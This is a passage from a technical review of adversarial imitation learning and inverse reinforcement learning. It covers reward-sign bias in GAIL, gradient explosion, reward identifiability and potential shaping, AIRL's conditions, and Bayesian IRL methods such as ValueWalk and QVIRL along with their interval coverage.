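The sign of the reward can matter more than anything the discriminator has learned. Positive rewards at every step encourage the agent to prolong an episode, while negative rewards encourage it to end the episode early, as in the Hopper example with 5 subtracted from the reward.

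Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, demonstrate the problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The ideal discriminator between these two policies outputs 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. Ho and Ermon's rewards are then 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the returns are

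$$\text{direct: }0.69+0.99\times1.10\approx1.78$$

$$\text{detour: }0.69+0+0.99^2\times0.69+0.99^3\times1.10\approx2.44$$

The detour scores higher than the direct route, even though the discriminator correctly gives the detour's backward step the lowest possible reward. The direct route would score higher only if the reward for the first step were below about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal.

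The same bias helps in tasks where the aim is to stay upright. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper using an untrained discriminator with its output fixed at 0.5, which gave every step a reward of 0.69. Without any demonstrations, the policy earned a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and more than BC's. An ideal discriminator gives the same constant reward after perfect imitation. A GAIL policy's score on Hopper therefore depends partly on the form of the reward as well as on the demonstrations.

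*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compares eight ways of turning *D* into a reward. The table shows normalised returns for five of them, with successful imitation scoring about 1. Falling ends the episode in the first three tasks but not in Half-Cheetah.

| Reward | Possible values | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − *D*) | Above 0 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
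| *D* | 0 to 1 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| e^*D* | 1 to 2.7 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 1.11 |
| Logit | Any | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| log *D* | Below 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.10 |

All five rewards work on Half-Cheetah, where the policy can't shorten the episode. On the other tasks, log *D* and the logit fail completely. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that the logit tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the untrained policy, so falling over quickly gives the best score. But e^*D* is always positive and still does badly, so the sign isn't the whole explanation. Wang suspects that its guaranteed reward of at least 1 per step, even for poor imitation, harms early learning.

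Wang concludes that Ho and Ermon's reward works better than Kostrikov and colleagues had suggested. The two papers' results are compatible because their tasks differ. In Wang's tasks that can end early, the goal is to survive. Kostrikov and colleagues also tested a robot arm that had to finish quickly, and the same reward failed completely on that task with 600 human demonstrations.

The size of the reward for poor behaviour matters too. At a logit of −2, which *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) associates with nearly random policies, Ho and Ermon's reward is still 0.13. A thousand such steps total 127, more than the 69 from a hundred steps of perfect imitation. The 2025 paper instead proposes an S-shaped reward between 0 and 1. This limits the reward for surviving while imitating poorly, but a reward that is never negative can still favour long episodes.

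Kostrikov and colleagues' own solution is to learn a reward for what follows the end of an episode. After a fall or a success, the agent enters an extra "absorbing" state and stays there, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state from the expert's episodes and the policy's. The reward is high if the expert finishes early and the policy takes longer, and low if the policy falls and the expert doesn't.

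Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, compared rewards with and without the absorbing state as part of a study of more than 50 design choices, training over 500,000 agents. Without the absorbing state, Ho and Ermon's reward did much better than the others on tasks with early endings. With it, the advantage disappeared, which means that much of the earlier success had come from the bias rather than imitation. The logit then worked best with demonstrations from trained policies, and −log(1 − *D*) worked best with human demonstrations.

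### Exploding gradients

Ho and Ermon's reward has no upper limit. It is 4.6 at *D* = 0.99 and 13.8 at *D* = 0.999999. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that an overconfident discriminator can give poor steps scores near 1 early in training, and the resulting jumps in reward destabilise the policy. Gradient updates can then become so large that the policy never recovers.

In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that gradients can explode in versions of GAIL with deterministic policies. This happened in four of 11 runs of one such version on Walker, although 11 runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely (the 95% interval is about 11% to 69%). In several failed runs, the discriminator's output was very close to 1. The versions with stochastic policies never failed, but they learned about ten times more slowly.

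Clipping the reward at 5, which affects only outputs above 0.993, made failures much rarer. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the outputs alone, because a policy that had already collapsed could also make the discriminator overconfident. Orsini and colleagues found only small gains from clipping this reward, so clipping may matter mainly in set-ups that are already unstable.

### When the optimiser is at fault

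A discriminator may show some of these symptoms without being the reason a policy fails to improve. In *TAD* (October 2026), Zhu and Wang adjusted a discriminator over several experiments before a change to the policy's training led to improvement.

The student was OpenVLA-OFT, a model with seven billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In a simulator, it had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. It initially succeeded 26.2% of the time. The teacher, a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning, succeeded 93.8% of the time. Zhu and Wang recorded 12,800 sets of the teacher's joint positions once and never queried the teacher again. A discriminator compared these with the student's joint positions, and the student's reward was the sum of the discriminator's scores over each attempt.

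The table lists their main configurations. The learning rate sets how far the policy's parameters move in each update. Success means the object reached the plate at some point during the attempt.

| Configuration | Policy's learning rate | Discriminator accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions, 100 discriminator updates per step | At most 10⁻⁵ | Near 0.998 | 25.4% |
| Weaker discriminator training | At most 10⁻⁵ | 0.7–0.8 | About 26% |
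| The same with the true task reward added | At most 10⁻⁵ | Not given | 26.6% |
| Joint positions only, logit as reward | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | About 0.78 | 26.2% |
| Same discriminator recipe | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Not given | 68.8% |
| Continued with four passes over each batch | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Not given | 76.6% |

Reducing the discriminator's accuracy to 0.7–0.8 did not improve the first result, which looks like a textbook case of saturation. Changing the discriminator's inputs and the form of the reward did not help either. The same recipe then worked with a policy learning rate 25 times as high.

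Two other results also suggest that the optimiser was responsible. Adding the true task reward, which cannot be misleading, hardly helped at the low learning rates. Zhu and Wang also tried having the teacher score each of the student's actions by the probability the teacher gives it, which provides much more detailed feedback. This method reached only 28.1% at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, but 81.6% at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

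The runs differed in length and sometimes in several settings at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the learning rate. Zhu and Wang therefore don't claim a causal threshold. They also trained each configuration only once. Still, a rise from 26.2% to 68.8% over 256 test attempts is far too large to be chance variation between attempts. The further rise to 76.6% is less certain, because its standard error is about four points if the two tests are independent, and the original run has no test at the same stage of training.

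A peak in success during training is poor evidence of imitation. When pure noise replaced the discriminator's score, success during training still peaked at 42%. This measure comes from attempts with randomly sampled actions, and it fluctuates widely. Even in the later part of the successful run, it ranged from 41.8% to 77.0%. Zhu and Wang did not test the noise-trained policy separately, so the 42% supports no stronger conclusion.

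The successful runs don't show that the discriminator had learned the task either. Joint positions don't show where the object is, so a reward based on them can't distinguish an arm that places the object from one that makes the same movements without it. In one attempt, the student put the object on the plate and then took it off. The best student had the object on the plate at the end of only 58.6% of attempts. The missing information may not be the cause, because the teacher also had the object on the plate less often at the end of an attempt (77.3%) than at any point during it (93.8%).

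Orsini and colleagues' much larger study also found that rescaling the networks' inputs often had a larger effect than changing the reward function, and that the best learning rate for the discriminator could be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. An engineer whose policy isn't improving can check the optimiser by training the same policy with the same settings on the simulator's true reward. If that fails too, adjusting the discriminator is unlikely to help until the policy can learn from the true reward.

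## What demonstrations cannot reveal about the reward

Even unlimited demonstrations could reveal no more than the probability that the expert takes each action in each state and the exact dynamics. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that this information would still leave one possible reward for every way of assigning values to the states.

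### One reward for every value function

The result applies to an expert who maximises reward plus entropy, as maximum causal entropy IRL assumes. The derivation uses two equations from the description of IQ-Learn.

1. The expert's policy is proportional to exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), and *V*(*s*) is the logarithm of the sum of exp *Q* over the actions. Therefore log π(*a*|*s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).
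2. By the soft Bellman equation, *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ𝔼[*V*(*s′*)], where the average runs over the states that the action can lead to.
3. Substituting this *Q* into the equation for log π and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The demonstrations reveal log π and the dynamics but not *V*, and any bounded function *V* of the state gives a reward for which π is soft-optimal. That reward is *r*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*) − γ𝔼[*V*(*s′*)], so *r* + γ𝔼[*V*(*s′*)] equals log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*). Exponentiating this, summing over actions and taking the logarithm gives *V*(*s*), because the action probabilities sum to one. *V* therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equation for *r*. That equation has only one bounded solution, so *V* is the soft value function and π is the soft-optimal policy.

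Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A model of the lane with 100 positions and 20 steering angles has 2,000 rewards, one for each pair of position and angle. The expert's policy provides 19 independent probabilities at each position, or 1,900 in total, which leaves 100 unknowns, one for each position. More drives make the estimates of the 1,900 probabilities more accurate but don't determine the remaining 100 unknowns.

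The simplest choice is *V* = 0, which makes the reward equal to log π. Every state then has the same value, so the expert has no reason to plan ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted expert.

The formula also applies only if the expert gives entropy a weight of 1. With a weight of λ, log π becomes λ log π, so an engineer who assumes twice the correct λ can fit the same behaviour with rewards twice as large. Demonstrations from an expert who always takes the same action in the same state reveal even less, because they do not show how much better one action is than another. A constant reward, under which all actions are equally good, would fit such an expert too.

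### Two states and two actions

Suppose there are two states, A and B. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expert chooses each action half the time in both states. The table shows the rewards that the formula gives for two choices of *V*.

| State and action | Flat reward: *V*(A) = 0, *V*(B) = 0 | Uneven reward: *V*(A) = 0, *V*(B) = 10 |
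|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| A, move | −0.693 | −9.693 |
| B, stay | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| B, move | −0.693 | 9.307 |

Both rewards produce the expert's policy. Under the uneven reward, moving out of A earns 9 less than staying, but it takes the agent to B, whose value of 10 is worth 9 after discounting. Moving out of B earns 9 more than staying, but gives up the same 9 in future value. The agent is therefore indifferent between moving and staying in both states.

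Now suppose the dynamics change so that "move" in B leads back to B. A policy trained on the flat reward still chooses each action with equal probability. Under the uneven reward, moving in B still earns 9 more than staying and no longer reduces future reward, so the new policy moves there with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁹), or about 0.9999. It also leaves A more than 99.9% of the time to reach B.

This strong preference is baseless if the flat reward is the true one. But if the uneven reward is true, an engineer who trains on the flat reward gets a policy that earns about 4.8 per step in B when it could earn 9.3. The original demonstrations don't show which reward is true.

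### Potential shaping

The two rewards differ by a shaping bonus like the one in the lane, γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −10. Any two rewards from the formula also differ by such a bonus, with Φ equal to minus the difference between their value functions. Adding a bonus of this form is called **potential shaping**. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that potential shaping never changes the best policy, and that no other kind of change preserves it under all possible dynamics.

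The two-state example is consistent with the theorem. The best policy changed because the table still contains the old bonus, which here is 10, as in the car with the quicker steering rack. If the engineer recalculates the bonus from the actual next state, "move" in B brings a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, the same as "stay", and the agent is indifferent again. But to recalculate it, the engineer must know which part of the reward is bonus, and the demonstrations can't show that.

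If actions have random outcomes and the reward may depend on the next state, demonstrations also cannot distinguish between rewards that have the same expected value for each state and action. For example, a reward of 10 for an outcome that occurs one time in ten has the same effect on the expert as a reward of 1 every time.

### An action with a known reward

Econometricians study the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, and Kang proves that the standard versions of dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning are equivalent. Econometricians usually solve the problem with an **anchor action**, whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the model specifies the cost of a new engine.

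If *a*₀ is the anchor, the formula for the reward becomes an equation for *V*:

$$V(s)=r(s,a_0)-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_0]$$

*V* is the only unknown in this equation, which has exactly one solution. The original formula then gives the reward of every other action. Suppose the engineer decides that "stay" earns 0 in both states. Then *V* = 0.693 + 0.9*V*, so *V* is 6.93 and the reward for "move" is also 0 in both states.

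Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit. But it does affect predictions about new dynamics. If the uneven reward is the true one, staying in B earns 1 more than staying in A. By setting both to 0, the engineer misses this difference and therefore also the difference of 9 between moving and staying in B. Small errors in the anchor can become large errors elsewhere, because an advantage of 1 per step adds up to 10 at this discount factor.

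An anchor therefore needs evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as a price. In driving, however, an engineer would probably not know the reward of any single steering angle at every position in the lane.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the action also narrows the set. In the two-state example, "stay" and "move" must then have the same reward in each state. This forces *V*(A) and *V*(B) to be equal, leaving only the flat reward, up to a constant.

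However, the assumption that the reward depends only on the state has to be true. If the expert is pursuing the uneven reward, a method that allows only state-based rewards will return the flat one and still reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, so a good fit only weakly supports the assumption. A poor fit is a warning that the assumption may be false. For example, an expert who stays 90% of the time in both A and B can't have a state-based reward, because preferring to stay in A would mean that A is the better state, and preferring to stay in B would mean the opposite. In the lane example, minus the squared distance from the centre depends only on the state, but a driver who also dislikes jerking the wheel has a reward that depends on the action too.

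AIRL relies on this assumption. With *g* as its reward term and *h* as its shaping function, Kang sets out what the identification theorem requires:

- The true reward, *g* and *h* all depend only on the state.
- Each action has a single possible outcome in each state.
- The states are linked. Two states are linked directly if there is a state, possibly one of the two, from which the agent can reach both in one step. A chain of such links must connect all the states.
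- Training reaches the exact optimum, where the policy matches the expert and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

Under these conditions, *h* equals *V* plus a constant *c*, and *g* equals the true reward plus (1 − γ)*c*. The proof compares two expressions for log π. At the optimum, AIRL's *f* equals log π, and so does *r*(*s*) + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*). Writing Δ for *h* − *V* and subtracting one expression from the other gives

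$$g(s)-r(s)=\Delta(s)-\gamma\,\Delta(s')$$

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so Δ must be the same at every state that can follow *s*. The links extend this equality to all states, which makes Δ constant.

The links can fail in ordinary environments. For example, suppose a piece on a chessboard must step to an adjacent square on every turn. Each step takes it to a square of the other colour, so no chain of links connects black squares to white ones. Adding 5 to the reward of every black square doesn't affect the best policy, since the piece has to alternate colours anyway. But if a new environment allows the piece to stand still, a policy trained on the altered reward may wait on a black square. Fu and colleagues note that the condition can hold if the agent can remain in each state, which on the chessboard would link every square to its neighbours.

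Random outcomes cause two more problems. AIRL's *f* depends on *h* at the next state that occurs, whereas log π is the same whichever state occurs, so in general *f* can't fit log π exactly. Even if the algorithm used the average of *h* over the possible next states, the argument above would show only that the average of Δ is the same for every action. For example, one action might lead to a state where Δ is 5, and another to states where it is 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both averages are 5, although Δ isn't constant. Kang therefore assumes dynamics under which only constant functions have the same average after every action. Fu and colleagues also state a theorem that doesn't assume deterministic dynamics, but in the proof they infer equal values from equal averages without this condition.

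The AIRL experiment suggests that the reward can be recovered when outcomes are random. It used small, randomly generated environments with 16 states, four actions and random transition probabilities, where only actions taken in one state earned a reward. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version whose reward could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward. Environments like these almost always satisfy Kang's extra condition, because comparing four actions in 16 states gives 48 equations for 16 unknown values of Δ.

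### Random matrices and large environments

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that AIRL's conditions hold naturally in large environments. They consider the matrix *P*, which contains the probability of going from each state to each other state in one step when the expert chooses the actions. In place of the condition on links, they require

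$$\mathrm{rank}(P-I)=|S|-1$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, |*S*| is the number of states and γ is close to 1. The rank is the number of independent equations. With one equation fewer than there are states, one unknown remains, which they take to be the harmless constant.

Since the transition matrix *P* is usually unknown, they treat it as random, with every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. They prove that as the number of states grows, *P* − *I* very probably has one singular value of exactly zero and all the others close to 1. Other singular values near zero would mean that small errors could have large effects. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states support this result. They conclude that AIRL's poor results in new environments come from the reinforcement-learning algorithm used with it, rather than from AIRL itself.

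The conclusion doesn't follow, because the condition can hold even when the demonstrations reveal nothing about the reward. Suppose both actions take the agent from A to B and from B to A. Then *P* − *I* has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so its rank is 1, as the condition requires. But the agent's choices don't affect where it goes, so we can't tell from the expert's behaviour whether A or B has the higher reward. The condition averages over the expert's actions, so it discards the comparison between actions, which is the only source of evidence about the reward.

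Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that keeps this comparison. Each action has its own transition matrix. Subtract the matrix of every other action from that of the first action, and stack the differences into one tall matrix *M*. A state-only reward is identifiable from one expert when

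$$\mathrm{rank}(M)=|S|-1$$

In the example, both actions do the same thing, so the difference between their matrices is zero and the condition correctly fails. If each action had its own independent random matrix, this stricter condition would almost certainly hold, so Zhang and colleagues' optimism may be justified for random dynamics.

Driving differs greatly from the random-matrix model, in which any state can lead to any other in a single step, because a car can reach only a few nearby positions in a tenth of a second. Zhang and colleagues extend their proof to environments with obstacles, but only if the obstacles affect a small part of the matrix. In their maze simulations, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers became wider. An engineer with a model of the dynamics can check Rolland and colleagues' condition directly.

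### Several experts with the same reward

Demonstrations reveal more if they come from experts who share a reward but face different dynamics or have different discount factors. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two such experts identify the reward up to a constant if the two settings differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that further ambiguity remains only if some change to the reward, other than adding a constant, is a shaping bonus in both environments.

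The two-state world and its altered version, where "move" in B leads back to B, pass this test. Staying has the same outcome in both worlds, so its bonus is the same in both only if they use the same Φ. Moving from B leads to A in one world and to B in the other, so its bonus is the same only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), which means the bonus must be a constant. An engineer who sees the second expert move half the time in B can therefore rule out the uneven reward.

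A second expert with a different discount factor can also distinguish the two rewards here. With a discount factor of 0.5, this expert would still choose at random under the flat reward, but under the uneven reward would stay in A and move out of B 98% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.89, the figure would be only 52.5%, and it would take about 1,600 recorded choices in B for the difference from 50% to reach two standard errors. Demonstrations from two experts can therefore reveal very little in practice even when they identify the reward in theory.

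Rolland and colleagues derive a similar rank condition for two experts and a reward that may depend on the action. In this case, the rank must be 2|*S*| − 1. In random environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was 35, as required, in all 100 trials. They also recovered the reward up to a constant on a grid of 100 squares, using either two experts whose moves were subject to different amounts of random error or two discount factors.

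Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable, however many experts are observed, if part of the state changes independently of everything the agent does. For example, a driver may love or hate rain, but steering doesn't affect the weather, so adding 5 to the reward whenever it rains doesn't change how anyone drives.

An ambiguous reward need not matter in a particular new environment. In their experiment on a grid with changing wind, the reward stayed ambiguous and experts beyond the fourth added no information, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was still optimal under a new distribution of winds. They prove more generally that if watching an expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward, every reward that fits the existing experts gives an optimal policy there. Otherwise, at least one of those rewards gives a worse policy.

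Restricting the form of the reward also helps identify it. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities based on sales, capital and investment, they recovered the weights exactly. As with state-only rewards, the result is reliable only if the assumption is true.

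A single expert with a deadline can replace several experts. At the last step the agent has no future to consider, so in B it would move with probability 0.9999 under the uneven reward and still choose at random under the flat one. Cao and colleagues prove that such evidence can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the analyst knows what the final state is worth, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

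All these results require the experts to share one reward, which two human drivers probably don't. One driver in two different cars comes closer to meeting this requirement, provided the driver has had time to adapt to both.

### Why IQ-Learn returns only one reward

IQ-Learn's objective has a unique solution only because it penalizes large rewards. Kang proves this by adding an arbitrary function *c*(*s*) to *Q*. This changes the recovered reward by *c*(*s*) − γ𝔼[*c*(*s′*)], which is another shaping bonus. The policy and the fit to the demonstrations stay the same, so only the penalty term changes.

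In the two-state example, IQ-Learn with the usual penalty on squared rewards returns a reward of 0 for all four state-action pairs. This reward fits the expert perfectly and incurs no penalty, so no other reward can do better. The zero reward differs from the flat reward only by a constant. IQ-Learn returns it even if the expert is pursuing the uneven reward, however many demonstrations it receives.

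The formula for the reward also explains the limitation that Garg and colleagues acknowledge, that IQ-Learn's rewards depend on the dynamics. Since *Q* equals log π + *V*, the reward that IQ-Learn reads off for one step is

$$Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')$$

This reward is log π plus a shaping bonus calculated from the actual next state. The bonus doesn't affect the best policy, and the best policy for log π is π itself, whatever the dynamics. So if an engineer retrains on this reward in a new environment, with the same discount factor and entropy weight, the optimal policy is still π. In the car with the quicker steering rack, the retrained policy would choose the same steering angles and overshoot. Fu and colleagues observed similar behaviour in AIRL without the state-only restriction, where the learned reward simply encouraged the agent to mimic the expert.

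Averaging the reward over the next states in the original environment doesn't solve the problem, because it produces a table of states and actions like the one for A and B, and the policy trained on that table in a new environment depends on which *V* the penalty happened to select. Garg and colleagues also describe a state-only version of IQ-Learn. Like AIRL, it can recover the true reward only if that reward doesn't depend on the action.

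## How to estimate the remaining uncertainty

Papers use the phrase "reward uncertainty" for three different things, and more demonstrations reduce only one of them.

More recordings reduce the error from limited demonstrations, but not the ambiguity about the reward. Suppose a driver who is 30 centimetres right of centre steers left in seven of ten recordings. A 95% confidence interval for the probability of steering left runs from 35% to 93%. With 7,000 out of 10,000 recordings, it runs from 69% to 71%.

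The reward itself can also be random. Driving over gravel usually does no harm but occasionally punctures a tyre, so the same action in the same state can earn different rewards. More data may allow a better description of this variation, but can't remove it. "Reward uncertainty" here means incomplete knowledge of the reward, so it does not include this randomness.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

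Bayesian IRL produces a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. It starts from a prior *p*(*R*), which states how plausible each reward is before anyone has seen the expert. The likelihood is the probability of the expert's recorded actions if *R* were the true reward. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, up to a constant:

$$p(R\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;p(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

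Here 𝒟 is the set of demonstrations, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The coefficient β sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. The expert chooses at random when β = 0 and almost never makes a mistake when β is very large.

Suppose an engineer considers two rewards equally plausible. The first makes steering left from 30 centimetres out worth 1 more than going straight, while the second makes both worth the same. With β = 2, steering left has a probability of 0.88 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second. After five recordings of steering left, the first reward is (0.88/0.5)⁵, or about 17, times as probable as the second.

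A third candidate could be the first reward plus a shaping bonus. The bonus changes *Q*\* by the same amount for every action in a state, so the third reward gives the expert's actions the same probabilities as the first. The ratio of the two rewards' posterior probabilities therefore equals their prior ratio. A Bayesian posterior represents this ambiguity, but its width in the ambiguous directions comes entirely from the prior.

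The computation is slow because the likelihood depends on *Q*\*, and finding *Q*\* for a given reward means solving the whole planning problem. The posterior usually has no closed form, so the standard approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling. The algorithm proposes a small change to the reward, solves the planning problem again, and accepts or rejects the change according to the new posterior probability. It may have to repeat this many thousands of times because small changes produce very similar samples.

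### Sampling values instead of rewards

Calculating a reward from *Q*-values is much easier than calculating *Q*-values from a reward. As in IQ-Learn, the Bellman equation gives the reward in one step, though here the next state's value is that of its best action. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this in ValueWalk, which proposes *Q*-values and calculates the reward from them. The calculation is also differentiable, so the sampler can use the gradient to make large moves towards plausible *Q*-values instead of small random ones.

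The table shows how many seconds the method and two baselines needed per effectively independent sample in small gridworlds. One baseline is PolicyWalk, the original Bayesian IRL algorithm, and the other is a version of PolicyWalk that uses the same gradient-based sampler as the method.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk, gradient-based | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
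| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk but 24 times as fast as the gradient-based version of PolicyWalk, so the better sampler accounts for part of the gain.

In the smallest gridworld, an agent walked to a goal worth 10 while avoiding a square worth −30. After 50 recorded steps, the posterior centred on the true reward for most squares, but the goal's reward could be positive or slightly negative. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent might have gone there only to escape from squares with even lower rewards. In the samples, the goal's reward was negative only when other squares' rewards were negative too, a connection that separate error bars for each square would hide.

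On three standard control tasks, including Lunar Lander, ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, an earlier Bayesian method, to approach the expert's performance. But ValueWalk took two to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL took one to five minutes.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid sampling during training. Their method, QVIRL, assumes that the unknown *Q*-values have a joint normal distribution, and trains a network to produce the means, standard deviations and correlations. Training raises the probability of the expert's actions and penalises reward distributions that are far from the prior. Because the value of the best action is not normally distributed, QVIRL replaces it with a normal approximation. For a step with one possible next state, the variance of the reward is then

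$$\sigma_R^2=\sigma_Q^2-2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,V')+\gamma^2\sigma_{V'}^2$$

where *V′* is the value of the next state. The covariance matters a great deal. Suppose *Q* and *V′* both have a standard deviation of 5, γ is 0.99, and their correlation is 0.98, as can happen when neighbouring states share the same unknown future. The reward then has a standard deviation of about 1. If we ignored the covariance, we would get 7.

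QVIRL also works on tasks far too large for ValueWalk. With 20 demonstrations and only the screen image as input, it scored 19.7 on the Atari game Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn. On both games, it gave held-out expert actions a higher probability than IQ-Learn did. This is evidence that it models behaviour better, but the comparison can't distinguish between rewards that predict the same actions.

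### Do the intervals contain the true reward?

A 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time, and only a simulation with a known reward can test this. Bajgar and colleagues ran the test for all three Bayesian methods on 100 random gridworlds with 64 squares, with five demonstrations of at most five steps in each gridworld. The log density is higher when a method gives more probability to the true reward. The policy's return is scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 100.

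| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Log density of true reward | Policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | −2.43 | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | −2.44 | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −7.57 | −22.2 |

AVRIL's intervals are far too narrow because it ties its reward distribution to a single estimate of the *Q*-function, which leaves out most of the uncertainty about future value. Their width also depends heavily on a setting that controls how tightly the two are tied. In a nine-square gridworld, raising the setting from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced nearly all the standard deviations to almost zero, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially brought back the prior.

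The good results for ValueWalk and QVIRL are less informative than they look because the researchers drew the true rewards from the distribution that the methods used as their prior. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would therefore also have about 90% coverage. If the prior's spread of 3 is a standard deviation, its log density would be about −2.52, only slightly below QVIRL's. With at most 25 recorded steps for 64 squares, the demonstrations seem to have reduced the uncertainty about individual rewards very little. The test shows that QVIRL approximates the correct posterior well, but not that its intervals would be reliable under a wrong prior.

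The methods also had the correct β and the exact dynamics, which nobody has for a human driver. In a separate experiment, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the wrong β and found that slightly underestimating the expert's rationality harmed its action predictions less than overestimating it. They did not measure the effect on the coverage of the reward intervals.

A further difficulty in continuous tasks is that the width of the intervals depends on the weight chosen for the prior in training. The published results for Lunar Lander, simulated highway driving and Atari cover returns and predicted actions, but not the share of true rewards that fall inside the intervals, although the simulators' rewards are known. The intervals also need training data from beyond the demonstrations, because QVIRL fits its posterior only where it has data. The QVIRL paper recommends adding states from other policies.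 Without them, the interval for a situation missing from the demonstrations, such as a car on the hard shoulder, is itself an extrapolation.

*Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) bounds a quantity that is often more useful, the return a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. The method draws rewards from the posterior, calculates the policy's loss under each, and sorts the losses. With 59 independent samples, for example, the largest loss is a 95% confidence upper bound on the 95th percentile of the loss. Across 200 random navigation tasks with known rewards, the true loss rarely exceeded the bounds, which were much tighter than those from a worst-case calculation. The stated confidence accounts for the limited number of samples, but not for an incorrect prior or β.

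Checks like these seem to be rare, and both of these used small gridworlds with artificial experts. No comparable test seems to exist with a human expert, whose true reward nobody knows.

### How coverage limits reward recovery

Error from limited demonstrations can also be bounded without a prior, provided that something else settles the ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this for a method called GenPQR. The engineer first chooses a reference policy μ and fixes the average reward *g*(*s*) that its actions earn in each state. An anchor action with a known reward is the special case where μ always chooses the same action. GenPQR then works in three steps:

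1. Fit a classifier to the expert's actions, and take the logarithm of its probabilities as an estimate of log π.
2. Estimate the *Q*-function of μ when the reward is log π − *g*.
3. Subtract the μ-weighted average of *Q* in each state, and add *g*.

If *r*\* is the reward that fits both the expert and the normalisation, the error of the estimate *r̂* satisfies

$$\lVert r^*-\hat r\rVert\le\sqrt{C_{\mu/\pi}}\left[\lVert Q-\hat Q\rVert+\left(1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\right)\lVert\log\pi-\log\hat\pi\rVert\right]$$

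The double bars stand for the root-mean-square error over the expert's state-action pairs. The first term in the brackets is the error from step 2, and the last is the error in the classifier's log-probabilities. *C*_μ/π is the largest ratio of μ's probability of an action to the expert's. *C*_cov multiplies this by two similar ratios for states, and is infinite if μ would visit states the expert never visits.

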